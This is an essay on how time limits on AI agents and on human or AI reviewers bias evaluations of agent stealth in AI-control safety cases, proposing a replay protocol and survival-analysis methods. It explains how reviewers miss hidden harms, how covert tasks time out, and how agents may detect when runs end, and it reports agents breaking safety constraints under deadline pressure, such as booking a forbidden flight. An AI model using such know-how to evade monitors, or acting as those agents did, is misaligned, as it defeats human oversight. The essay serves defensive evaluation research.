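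An exponential curve fitted these results only roughly, but better than a straight line did. With Lijo's estimated time constant of 3.1 lookups, the curve would give 28%, 62% and 95% for one, three and nine lookups. There was no ceiling, because the accounts contained everything the reviewer needed. Each data point comes from 25 drafts, and the work is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

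In another experiment, the reviewer could make unlimited lookups, and Lijo changed only the error rate it was given. The true rate was 30%, with errors in 12 of the 40 drafts. When the reviewer was given that rate, it checked all 40 drafts and no error got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups for 29 of the drafts, and nine drafts went out with a wrong figure. The evasion rate among faulty drafts therefore rose from zero to 75%.

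The prompt set penalties for each lookup and each missed error, and at a 3% error rate those penalties made a full check not worthwhile. The reviewer had been given a false premise and was mostly following its instructions. When it looked up a line that exposed an error, it always corrected the figure, unlike the people in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, who sometimes misread the evidence. Experiments on people are needed to find out how much their checking depends on the error rate they expect.

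### Which way a limit pushes the result

If more time helps reviewers catch faults, a study that gives them less time than they have in deployment will overstate evasion, and one that gives them more will understate it. For example, if a company's reviewers spend ten minutes on each item, they will miss 49% of plain faults on the illustrative curve. A study that allowed three minutes per item would report 79%, and one that allowed thirty minutes would report 24%.

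For an inability safety case, giving reviewers too much time in the evaluation is a more dangerous mistake than giving them too little, because it makes the model look less capable of evasion than it will be in deployment. A developer who can't match the deployment time limit exactly should therefore err toward a shorter one. This may cause false alarms, in which a company rejects a model that its own reviewers, with more time, could have supervised safely.

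The comparison has to use the minutes that reviewers actually spend. If a study allows thirty minutes but its participants stop after six, it is close to a six-minute study for this purpose. Deployed reviewers may stop even sooner because of approval fatigue and other work. The worse-than-chance results on QuALITY suggest that extra time could also make reviewers less accurate if they spend it reading the model's own arguments for a wrong answer.

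Study participants also have more reason to expect trouble than deployed reviewers do. Half of the outputs in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study were wrong, and two-thirds of the tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study began with a defect. A reviewer at work may see hundreds of sound actions for each harmful one. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. A study can therefore give participants exactly as much time as deployed reviewers get and still understate how often agents evade review.

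Even a time limit that perfectly matched one company's practice would measure the evasion rate at that company, not the model's stealth. With ten minutes, a reviewer misses an undisguised fault 49% of the time. Hiding the fault in tangled code raises this to 69%, an increase of about 19 percentage points before rounding. The same disguise adds only 10 points at three minutes, because the reviewer misses most undisguised faults anyway, and 4 points at an hour, because the reviewer has time to see through it.

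## Time limits on the AI agent

Short time limits on the agent tend to lower evasion rates, because some runs end before the agent has finished, whereas short limits on reviewers tend to raise them. Evaluators usually need a limit on the agent, since it may run for days and every hour costs money.

### Four kinds of budget

An evaluator can cap an agent's elapsed time, steps, tokens or spending. A step is one turn of the agent's loop, in which the model reads the latest results and then writes text or calls a tool.

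A wall-clock limit, which caps elapsed time, favours a model that generates text quickly or runs on fast hardware. A step limit favours one that does a lot in each step, such as by writing one long script where another model would issue ten commands. A token limit favours a terse model over one that reasons at length, and a money limit favours a cheap model, even if it needs more steps.

The ranking of two models can therefore reverse when the limit changes. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents solve scientific problems, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold, by finding and running a published specialist model. The table compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 with the largest of three open-weight Qwen models on three of the four tasks. The token figures are calculated from the published totals and count text each time the model processes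 it.

| Average per run | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 244 seconds | 342 seconds |
| Steps | 13.5 | 24.7 |
| Tokens | 180,000 | 469,000 |
| Cost at list prices | $0.41 | $0.32 |

Tight caps on time, steps or tokens would favour Sonnet 5 here, and a tight cap on money would favour the Qwen model. The money comparison depends on which prices are used, because Anthropic charges less for text that its system has recently processed. Anthropic's actual bill came to about $0.15 a run.

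Wiedmann and colleagues limited time rather than steps because steps vary so much in length. One step may read a file and the next may train a model for several minutes. But a wall-clock limit makes it harder to separate speed from skill, because a faster agent can do more before time runs out. A step limit removes most of that advantage, although an agent can still put an hour's work into one command.

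### Runs that end before their outcome is known

Imagine two models that each succeed in 60% of runs if the evaluator leaves them alone. Successful runs take the quick model 20 minutes on average and the slow model 60. The times follow an exponential distribution, so a run that is going to succeed has the same chance of finishing in the next minute however long it has already lasted. If the limit is *L* minutes and the average is *m*, the share of runs that succeed in time is:

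0.6 × (1 − exp(−*L*/*m*))

| Time limit (invented example) | Quick model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 24% | 9% |
| 30 minutes | 47% | 24% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 38% |
| 4 hours | 60% | 59% |

With a 30-minute limit, the quick model looks about twice as capable as the slower one, but with a four-hour limit the two are practically equal. The gap peaks at 33 minutes, so 30 minutes is close to the worst limit for this comparison.

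The quick model scores the same at 10 minutes as the slow one does at 30, because the score depends only on the ratio of the time limit to the average time. If a company moved the slow model to a system that did everything three times as fast, its score at 30 minutes would rise from 24% to 47%, although it could solve no more problems than before without a time limit.

When an evaluator stops a run at 30 minutes, nobody knows whether it would have succeeded at 40. Statisticians call this censoring. Counting the run as a failure understates the model's ability. Leaving it out can also mislead, because runs that finish within the limit may not be typical. Statistical corrections exist, but they require a record of when and why each run ended.

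### Why covert work is more likely to time out

A scheming agent usually has to do its assigned work as well, so the covert task takes extra time. Suppose an agent would always complete both tasks if it had enough time. It spends an average of 20 minutes on the assigned task and then an average of 20 more on the covert one, with both times varying as in the last example. Under a 30-minute limit, it finishes the assigned task in 78% of runs but both tasks in only 44%.

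An evaluator would see an agent that works competently but usually fails at the covert task, and might well conclude that it lacks stealth. The error grows if the agent takes time to cover its tracks. If the covert task then averages 40 minutes, the agent finishes both tasks in 28% of runs, so it scores lower despite being a better saboteur. With a four-hour limit, both versions of the agent would finish both tasks in more than 99% of runs.

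This error makes an inability safety case look stronger than it is. A developer who doesn't know how long an agent will run in deployment should therefore test with a generous time limit. A four-hour test that began with the first leak at Hugging Face would have ended more than seven hours before the agents ran their first commands there.

If a company also stops its deployed agents after 30 minutes, the test is fair for a single run. But agents can pass work on to later agents, as they did in the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

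### Comparisons with people

RE-Bench, published by Wijk and colleagues in 2024, made it well known that time limits affect comparisons between AI agents and human experts. It gave both the same machine-learning engineering problems. The agents did better than the experts when both had two hours, and worse when both had longer.

*PaperBench* (2025) found the same pattern in a test of replicating published AI research. OpenAI's o1 model led the human participants early in a 36-hour run, but they overtook it after 24 hours. The model earned most of its score in the first hour, when it wrote a lot of code quickly, and gained little after that. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper. Agents have improved a great deal since o1, so these results are out of date, but they show that the winner can depend on the time limit.

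The advice to set generous time limits is harder to apply when an agent is compared with people. A short limit understates what an agent can do, but it may understate what people can do even more. Google DeepMind's safety case compares the model's stealth with that of the most skilled humans. If agents' scores still level off sooner than people's, a longer test would raise the agent's score but also widen people's lead. That would weaken the evidence that the model can't hide a harmful action, while strengthening the evidence that it is less stealthy than a person.

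### What METR's time horizon measures

METR publishes a widely quoted measure of AI progress called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains that a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, regardless of how long the agent takes.

Two models could both have a time horizon of eight hours even if one finishes such tasks in 20 minutes and the other takes 16 hours. The first would work 24 times as fast as a person and could overwhelm a reviewer, while the second would take twice as long as a person and might be easy to follow. A rising time horizon shows that agents can handle harder tasks, which may matter for scheming, but not that they are getting faster.

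The measure also depends on the time limits set for humans. Human experts on RE-Bench had a fixed eight hours to score as highly as they could. METR therefore counts six RE-Bench tasks as eight hours long, and an agent passes a task if it matches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours on it. Those people could use AI tools, which may have raised the score an agent needs to pass.

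### Does more time help current agents?

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on building a predictor from a table of data, with time limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds. The tasks came from four data-science contests on Kaggle. In 23 of the 40 combinations of model and contest, the median result never got worse as the limit rose. If time made no difference, about seven combinations would show that pattern by chance.

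For the leading models, though, the gains could be small. MiniMax-M2.1 was the best at forecasting shop visits under all three limits, and five times as much time cut its error by only 2%. In a contest to predict which bank customers will leave, MiniMax-M2.1 led at 240 seconds with a score of 0.927 out of a possible 1, and GPT OSS 120B led at 1,200 seconds with 0.928, so the change of leader means little.

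The design makes the effect of time hard to isolate. The 1,200-second runs came with different instructions, which steered the agent towards a particular method. Each median uses the first five successful runs, so a model that often times out can have the same median as one that never does, although Pinchuk reports success rates separately. The logs also lack token counts, so it isn't clear whether agents used the extra time to think more or to run longer computations.

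Wiedmann and colleagues set time limits of 5, 10 and 20 minutes. In their main experiment, 19.3% of 8,640 runs ran out of time and received no score. The share was 5% for a multiple-choice astronomy test and 38% for RNA folding.

Wiedmann and colleagues left unfinished runs out of their average scores, so changing the time limit could also change which runs were counted. The smallest Qwen model finished more often with a longer limit, but its average score fell. Its work may have gotten worse, or weak runs that would have timed out at 5 minutes may have finished at 20 and pulled the average down. To find out, the researchers compared only configurations that finished at least three of their five runs under every limit. On these, the model scored 0.81 at 5 minutes and 0.82 at 20, where 1 means matching the specialist. At least part of the fall therefore came from the change in which runs finished.

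More time can also lower an agent's score. One task was to estimate from images how far the light of distant galaxies has shifted towards red. On the scale for this task, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Agents with no guidance about the specialist model scored −0.43 with 5 minutes and −0.71 with 20. Wiedmann and colleagues think these agents carried on with a wrong approach. When agents knew how to load and run the specialist model, extra time improved their scores.

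The invented example assumes that every model has a fixed chance of success, which will show if the model has enough time. These results suggest that the assumption holds better for an agent that knows what to do. By analogy, a generous time limit in a stealth test may reveal little if the agent doesn't know how the monitoring works, because it may spend the extra hours on a plan that can't work. If the agent then learned about the monitoring in deployment, it could do much better than it did in the test.

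### Where the minutes go

Waiting for tools can use up more of a wall-clock limit than generating text does, which reduces the advantage of models that generate quickly. Wiedmann and colleagues measured both parts of each run and found that, for the five models they tested, tools took between 54% and 73% of the time.

Sonnet 5 was the most sensitive to the time limit. Its scores depended more on the limit than on the amount of information in the prompt, while information mattered most for the Qwen models. Sonnet 5 took only 3.6 steps a minute, against six or more for the others, and spent 73% of its time on tools. It generated 84 tokens a second, in the middle of the group, so faster generation can't explain its sensitivity.

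If tools take 73% of a run, doubling the speed of generation shortens the run by only 13.5%. A 20-minute limit would then allow as much work as a limit of about 23 minutes did before. The evaluator's choice of computer may matter more. A safety team that tests an agent on slower machines than the company uses will see more timeouts, and may wrongly conclude that the agent can't do the tasks.

The agents in this study had to run scientific models on a graphics processor, which takes time. An agent that mainly writes emails would spend a smaller share of its time on tools, so faster text generation would speed it up more.

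### Agents that don't use the time they have

Raising a limit only helps if the agent keeps working. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether agents can work for as long as a user asks. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, removed the usual time caps and added an instruction to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent tried every task at three durations.

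| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs ending within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical factor by which runs missed it | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in run time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, regardless of how long it was told to work. It usually ran over when given a short time and stopped early when given a long one. OpenAI's Astra stayed close to the requested time, but it did not always work until the end. Of 158 Astra runs whose records were clear enough to classify, 74 ended with the agent rechecking earlier work, and in 14 the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command that only waited.

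In AgentTime, the longest requested time was typically 16 times the shortest. Scores were the same at both for nearly two-thirds of tasks and higher at the longest for only about a quarter. These results may understate what short tests lose, because the requested times were not hard limits. Fable 5.1 exceeded 79% of the shortest requests, typically taking 1.8 times as long, and a hard limit would have cut those runs off. Even without one, Fable 5.1 scored 36% on one computer-use task when asked to take 15 minutes and 100% when asked to take an hour.

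A sense of time could help an agent to scheme, for example by helping it finish a covert task before a cut-off. The agents in AgentTime seem to rely heavily on clocks and timestamps. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Sol how long a finished run had taken, its answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07. After they removed the time cues from the record, the factor rose to 5.4, though most of that error came from runs on short exam questions.

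Agents may also try to find out when their runs will end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation into agents that did this using an outside signal. These agents are believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko add that stopping early or waiting is not in itself evidence that an agent is evading a monitor.

Larger budgets can go unused too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Both agents stopped with hours left and less than half of the money spent, although they could check their spending and had instructions encouraging them to use what remained. They also had good reason to continue, because the AI reviews they had to obtain never recommended acceptance. The human researchers who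 wrote the original papers rejected both results.

The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with another model and different surrounding software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

In a safety case, then, the time limit alone is weak evidence of how hard a test was. A developer may report that a model had six days to attempt sabotage and failed, even though the model stopped trying on the first afternoon. The reviewer who stops after 6 minutes of a 30-minute allowance presents a similar problem. It's more worrying in an agent because a change of instructions or software might keep the same model working for the full six days.

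### More attempts

An evaluator can also spend a larger budget on new attempts instead of longer ones. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three models up to five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. The average score rose from 67.6% to 82.0% when automatic tests identified a successful attempt, but only from 68.2% to 72.3% when the model had to pick its own best attempt.

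If every attempt at every task had the same independent 67.6% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would have succeeded 99.6% of the time. The actual figure was much lower because failures clustered on the same hard tasks. Extra attempts helped in some cases where the agent had failed by chance, but not where it lacked the ability to do the task.

A scheming agent could rarely test whether a reviewer has noticed something, and detection might end its chances altogether, so one attempt may be the right number for an evaluation. But an agent that can rehearse against a copy of the monitoring software is in much the same position as the models with automatic tests, and a single attempt would understate what it could do.

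### A deadline is also an instruction

Telling an agent about a time limit may change what it tries to do, as well as how much it can finish. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without air travel. After finding that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, the agent decided that the urgency justified an exception and chose to book a flight. When the prompt did not stress urgency, the agent found the same problem and declined the task.

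That is a single case. Across their wider experiments, GPT-4o, now an old model, satisfied 71% of its safety constraints under low pressure but only 55% under high pressure, while its success at the assigned goals rose from 61% to 69%. But high pressure often meant that the agent couldn't complete the task without breaking a rule, so these figures don't show the effect of the deadline alone.

Jiang and Tang also tried shielding the part of the agent that makes plans from urgent messages and failed tool calls. They conclude that perceived pressure causes the violations, but their results support this unevenly. Shielding reduced the fall in compliance from 22 to 13 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 17 to 15 for GPT-4o.

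*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested pressure on a larger scale. Each scenario offered the model a safe tool and a forbidden one, and explained the harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returned an error. The model then received up to twelve increasingly urgent messages. In the scenarios about time, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour, while the messages also described worse consequences and closer supervision.

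Models used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average under the full sequence of messages. That figure pools six kinds of pressure, including threats to the model's budget and offers of more power, so it does not isolate the effect of deadlines. Sehwag and colleagues examined four models more closely and found that every kind of pressure, including time pressure, increased misuse.

Some of the increase may have come from giving the models more chances. Without pressure, a model had at most 12 turns in which to choose the forbidden tool, but with all the pressure messages it had up to 156. OpenAI's o3 misused the tool in about 2.2% of scenarios without pressure. Thirteen independent rounds of 12 turns at that rate would produce misuse in about 25% of scenarios even if the messages had no effect. However, Sehwag and colleagues report that misuse often began as soon as the pressure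 did, which suggests that the messages themselves mattered.

These experiments measure a model's inclination to break a rule, and breaking it did not require stealth. Scheming does, so announcing a short deadline in a test of scheming could make an agent more likely to try but less likely to succeed. Suppose the deadline raises the share of runs in which an agent attempts something forbidden from 10% to 30%, but cuts the success rate of those attempts from 60% to 20%. The agent succeeds in 6% of all runs with or without the deadline. An evaluator who counted only successes would conclude that the deadline had made no difference, although the agent had tried three times as often.

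## Study designs that separate speed from skill

To separate speed from skill, an evaluator has to change one condition and hold the others constant, as in the two-by-two example. This is difficult with a live agent, which acts slightly differently on every run. With a recording, the evaluator can show identical actions to different reviewers under different conditions.

### A replay protocol

1. Fix the task and the harmful outcome before running the agent. Suppose the agent has to update a company's billing software, and the harm is giving an outside account access to customer records. The evaluator also decides what counts as catching it, such as naming the action that opened the access.
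2. Record the agent's actions once, at its natural pace and with a generous time limit. Make one recording in which the agent has instructions to hide the harmful step and another in which it takes the step openly. Add many harmless recordings, which measure false alarms and stop reviewers from expecting harm every time.
3. Replay the recordings at several speeds and volumes. A run of 70 actions lasts 10 minutes at 7 actions a minute and 70 minutes at one. The replay should stretch the gaps between actions but not the actions themselves, so a two-second deletion still takes two seconds. To raise the volume without changing the pace, show the run alongside runs by nine other agents.
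4. Vary review time independently. A slower replay also gives reviewers more time, so another group should watch the fast replay and then get an extra hour with the log.
5. Give one more group the log and no time limit.
6. Plot the share of reviewers who have caught the harm against time, with a curve and an interval for each condition, instead of reporting one score.

Chance should decide which condition a reviewer gets, and nobody should see the same run twice. The results might look like this:

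| Condition (invented results) | Time available | Reviewers who miss the hidden harm | Reviewers who miss the open harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast replay | 10 minutes | 70% | 50% |
| Fast replay, then the log | 70 minutes | 40% | 15% |
| Slow replay | 70 minutes | 35% | 10% |
| Log with no time limit | As long as they like | 25% | 5% |

Slowing the replay cuts the miss rate for the hidden harm from 70% to 35%, and the company could expect a similar gain from slowing the agent. But slowing the replay also gives reviewers an extra hour, and that hour alone, with the pace unchanged, cuts the miss rate to 40%. The remaining 5 points reflect either the slower pace or the difference between watching actions arrive and rereading them afterwards.

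With no time limit, 25% of reviewers still miss the hidden harm, which speed can't explain. Even when the harm is open, 5% miss it, perhaps because they don't know what the access setting does. The other 20 percentage points come from the disguise and are the best measure of stealth in the table, at least against these reviewers.

The evaluator should also record when reviewers reach each verdict, because catching a harmful action late may not prevent the harm. The evaluator should then report both how often reviewers caught harmful actions and how often they caught them in time.

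If 12 of 40 reviewers miss a harm, the miss rate is 30%, but with so small a sample the 95% interval runs from 18% to 45%. Results from 40 people watching one run may also not carry over to other runs, so it would be better to use ten runs with four reviewers each and allow for differences between runs. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also advise separately measuring any unrelated skill that a task depends on. The open harm does this here by showing how much reviewers miss when the agent hides nothing.

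### A study that used recorded video

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, used replay to study how people supervise Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. They built 16 websites, each with a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching a video. The researchers used video to avoid long waits and variation in a live agent's behaviour. Participants could pause the video. Letting it run counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement.

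Tang and colleagues write that supervision made participants less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published rates show an improvement in 10, no change in 4 and a decline in 2. In the ticked-box task, avoidance rose from 33% without supervision to 80% with it, which is consistent with 4 of 12 people and 8 of 10. The 95% intervals are roughly 14% to 61% and 49% to 94%, so even this large difference is uncertain.

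Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and that they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Pace therefore probably mattered. But Tang and colleagues did not vary the speed of the video, and participants could pause it, so we can't tell from the study how much pace mattered.

Medical researchers have varied review speed in studies of capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera and a doctor watches the recording later. *First Brazilian expert consensus for video capsule endoscopy and balloon-assisted enteroscopy* cites comparative studies in which faster reading saved time but led to a small, measurable fall in the detection of lesions. It recommends about 10 frames a second when the doctor views one frame at a time, and slower viewing in the upper small bowel.

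Unlike a lesion examined by a doctor, an agent may react to its reviewer. The recorded Operator could not change course or explain itself when a participant objected. Replay therefore misses what a live scheming agent might do, such as drop its plan when challenged, offer an innocent explanation, or wait until the reviewer is busy.

An evaluator should therefore add a smaller live experiment with the same task and one or two of the same review conditions. If reviewers miss much more of the agent's misconduct there than in the replay, the agent may be adapting to them. An option that takes fewer resources is to restart the agent from its recorded state when a reviewer objects and continue live from there.

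### What test designers know about speed

Psychologists who design tests for people have long tried to separate speed from ability. *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (van der Linden, 2009) describes a distinction that Gulliksen drew in 1950 between pure speed tests and pure power tests. A pure speed test measures only pace, using an unlimited supply of questions easy enough for everyone to answer correctly. In a pure power test, the questions are harder, there is no time limit, and only the number of correct answers matters.

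The no-limit condition in the replay protocol is close to a power test, while a 30-minute stealth test mixes speed and power. Van der Linden argues that every real test is a mixture, so test designers should record the time and the correctness of each answer and model them separately. His equation for time is:

ln *T*ij = *β*i − *τ*j + *ε*ij

*T*ij is the time that person *j* takes on question *i*, and ln is the natural logarithm. *β*i (beta) is the question's time demand, which he calls time intensity. *τ*j (tau) is the person's speed, with zero as the average, and is unrelated to the *τ* of the detection curve. *ε*ij (epsilon) is normally distributed random noise with an average of zero and a spread that can differ between questions.

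Ability has its own equation. In a simple version, the probability that person *j* answers question *i* correctly is:

*P*ij = 1/(1 + exp(−(*θ*j − *b*i)))

Here *θ*j (theta) is the person's ability and *b*i is the question's difficulty. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items* (van der Linden, 2005) uses a fuller version that allows for guessing. The time and ability equations share no parameters, and a further layer of the model estimates how speed and ability vary together across people.

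Van der Linden illustrates the difference between time and speed with two sums, 375 + 229 and 375 + 229 + 58 + 79. Suppose Ana answers the short sum in 9 seconds and Ben answers the long one in 13, while people of average speed take 10 and 20 seconds. The time demands are then ln 10 = 2.30 and ln 20 = 3.00. Ignoring noise, Ana's speed is 2.30 − ln 9 = 0.11 and Ben's is 3.00 − ln 13 = 0.43. Converted back from logarithms, these speeds are 1.1 and 1.5 times the average, so Ben works faster than Ana although he took longer.

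At her speed, Ana would need 18 seconds for the long sum. A 15-second limit would fail her and pass Ben, even if they can add equally well. In a stealth test, *τ* would be the agent's speed and *θ* its skill at hiding, and a short limit could likewise make a difference in speed look like a difference in skill.

Giving every test the same time limit doesn't solve this problem. Becker, Debeer and colleagues point out that when versions of a test differ in how much they rush people, estimates of a person's ability may depend on which version they take. Two stealth tests that each have a 30-minute limit are not comparable if one requires much more work.

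Speed is also a poor guide to ability across people. In the studies van der Linden reviews, the correlation between them ranged from −0.65 on one test to 0.30 on others. He argues that the only way to show a trade-off between speed and ability is to make the same person work faster or slower. To find out whether an agent hides its actions less well when it works faster, an evaluator would have to rerun that agent under different limits rather than compare fast models with slow ones.

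### Do AI agents fit the model?

The time equation assumes that each test-taker works at a steady speed, which is nearly true of people. In an accountancy exam where questions took about a minute on average, test-takers were slower at the start, but by no more than 1.3 seconds on average. An agent's pace can change much more when a tool is slow or a server is busy.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that an AI system's response time often reflects hardware, network delays and the grouping of requests more than ability. They suggest that time may become informative again for systems that decide how long to reason. In their version of the equation, the evaluator can count reasoning tokens or computation instead of seconds, and an extra term accounts for hardware and server load. Their experiments deal with the wording of questions, so they do not test this proposal. Tokens are a better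 measure of the work a covert task takes, but reviewers still have to keep up with the agent in real time, whatever the cause of its pace.

Van der Linden also assumes that, for a given person and question, the time taken is independent of whether the answer is right. Researchers tested this on the accountancy exam and found only negligible violations, equivalent to an average shift of 0.47 seconds in response times. The assumption could easily be false for agents. A stuck agent may repeat itself until the limit, so that its failures are slow, while one that gives up early fails quickly. An evaluator can check by running an agent on the same task a hundred times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and comparing the times of successes and failures. This is hard to do with people because they may remember the question.

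The layer that links speed and ability needs many test-takers, but there are few leading AI models. Borrowed methods can also measure the wrong thing. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that estimates of underlying abilities from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. An estimate of *θ* from a set of stealth tests might likewise reflect general capability.

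The equations probably suit the human reviewers better than the agent, since they could separate a slow but careful reviewer from a quick but careless one. But van der Linden warns that his model can't handle reading tests in which some people read the whole passage and others jump back and forth, and reviewers can read a long log in either way.

### Runs that end too early

Survival analysis, a set of methods developed to study how long patients live, helps with censoring. It uses the fact that the agent in an unfinished run had not succeeded by the time the run stopped.

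Suppose an evaluator starts ten runs of a covert task. Two succeed, at 10 and 20 minutes. An outage stops four others at 30 minutes. Of the remaining four, two succeed at 40 and 50 minutes and two reach the 60-minute limit. Counting the stopped runs as failures gives a success rate of 40%, and leaving them out gives 67%.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator is a compromise. Each time a run succeeds, it calculates what share of the runs still going just before that moment did not succeed then. It multiplies these shares together to estimate the share of runs without a success. Here the product is 9/10 × 8/9 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 40% after an hour, so the estimated success rate is 60%.

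This estimate assumes that the stopped runs were as likely to succeed as the ones that continued, which is reasonable for a random outage. But if a staff member had stopped those four runs because they looked stuck, perhaps none would have succeeded, and the true rate would be 40%. If all four would have succeeded, it would be 80%. An evaluator who doesn't know why runs stopped should report the whole range, 40% to 80%.

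When every run has the same limit, the method also gives no estimate for anything after the limit, and a curve extended beyond it is a guess. If the runs that would have failed are also the slow ones, most of the unfinished runs will never succeed, and the extended curve will overstate the agent's chance of success. The best remedy is to pick some runs at random and let them continue for hours. If an agent gives up or a reviewer catches it, the run has an outcome, so the evaluator should not treat it as censored.

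Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied survival analysis to 84,540 runs of a marshmallow test for AI agents. An agent could take a small reward at any point or wait 20 steps for a larger one, and they treated agents still waiting at the end as censored. They report that 17.6% took the small reward, including 6.2% that took it at the outset. A final score would not have shown this early cluster. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) adds 95% intervals to the same kind of survival curve. In a replay study, the event would be a reviewer catching the harm, and the curve would show whether that usually happens in the first few minutes or after a long search.

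Survival curves can also mislead when they combine different tasks. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents have a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a person. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves can't establish that the risk falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same shape.

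Running each task more than once helps distinguish an agent that reliably gets past certain reviews from one that occasionally gets past any of them. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its attempts overall. If every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, two attempts at the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always succeeds at half of the tasks and never at the rest, the figure is 50%. A stealth test that runs each task once can't tell these cases apart, because the overall success rate is the same in both. Zhao warns that runs launched together may produce matching results too often because they share infrastructure, so evaluators should spread the repeats over separate batches.

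### Objections

A company that will run its agent at full speed can use the fast replay, with its usual review time, to predict what will happen in deployment, even if it considers a slowed test unrealistic. The slow replay shows how much the company could gain by slowing the agent and how much harm would remain. Replay also changes only what the reviewer sees, whereas adding pauses to a live run could cause logins to expire or alter the timestamps that agents use to judge time.

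A model may recognise a test and behave differently. Replay limits this problem because reviewers see the same recorded behaviour in every condition, even if the agent was holding back. The difference between the fast and slow replays still shows how pace affects reviewers faced with that behaviour. However, the 20 points for disguise could be much too low, and changing the replay speed would not reveal this.

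Tang and colleagues paid human reviewers $25 an hour. At that rate, 40 people for each of the eight results in the table would cost about $8,000, if those without a time limit took 90 minutes on average. Showing nine harmless runs for every harmful one would raise the cost to about $80,000. An evaluator with less money could test only the company's planned arrangement and the no-limit condition, which would show how much harm gets through and how much of it more time would prevent.

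Paid participants also differ from staff who know the company's systems. Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, so researchers know little about oversight in the workplace. An evaluator can have a few staff reviewers repeat part of the experiment and check whether their results match those of the paid participants. Using harmful actions that an agent produced itself also helps, since Lijo cautions that faults planted by researchers can make detection look better than it is.

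AI reviewers can keep up with a fast agent, but they make mistakes of their own. Lijo cites a study in which misleading metadata impaired AI code review. Removing the metadata restored detection, but warning the reviewers about it did not.

### What an evaluation report should state about time

- The limit on the agent in minutes, steps, tokens or money, the hardware it ran on, and whether it knew about the limit.
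- How many runs reached the limit, how the evaluator scored them, and what the result would be if all of them had failed or all had succeeded.
- The agent's average pace, its fastest burst, and the number of agents working at once.
- Who the reviewers were, how long they had, how long they actually spent, and what share of the actions they opened.
- How long verdicts took, and how many came before the action had its effect.
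- Miss rates and false-alarm rates for each pace and review time, including the no-limit condition, with intervals and the number of runs and reviewers behind them.
- The pace and review time expected in deployment, and how large a change in either would require a new test.
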